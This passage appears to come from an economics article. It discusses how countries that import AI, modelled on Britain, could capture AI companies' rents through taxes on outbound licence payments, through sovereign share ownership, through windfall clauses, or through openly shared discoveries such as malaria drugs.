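People in other countries may also pay for the profits that Americans share. Wossnig models an economy like Britain's, which imports its AI, and assumes that AI companies' rents come to about an eighth of national output. Most of that money leaves the country as licence fees. If a British company replaces $10 million of wages with a $10 million fee to an American AI company, it can deduct the fee from its taxable profit just as it deducted the wages, but Britain loses the tax that workers would have paid on those wages. In the model, corporate taxes and taxes on robots or tokens largely miss these rents, but a tax on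 payments leaving the country can reach them. A 10% tax would raise $1 million from the fee, unless the AI company raised its price to compensate.

Foreign governments can also buy shares in American AI companies, as Norway does. This is a good option for countries that already have savings, but not much use to poor ones. A windfall clause could send money to any country, but only if a company earned enough to trigger it. Sharing discoveries requires neither savings nor a windfall. If anyone is allowed to make a malaria drug, people in Nigeria can benefit even if their government doesn't own a share in the company that discovered it.
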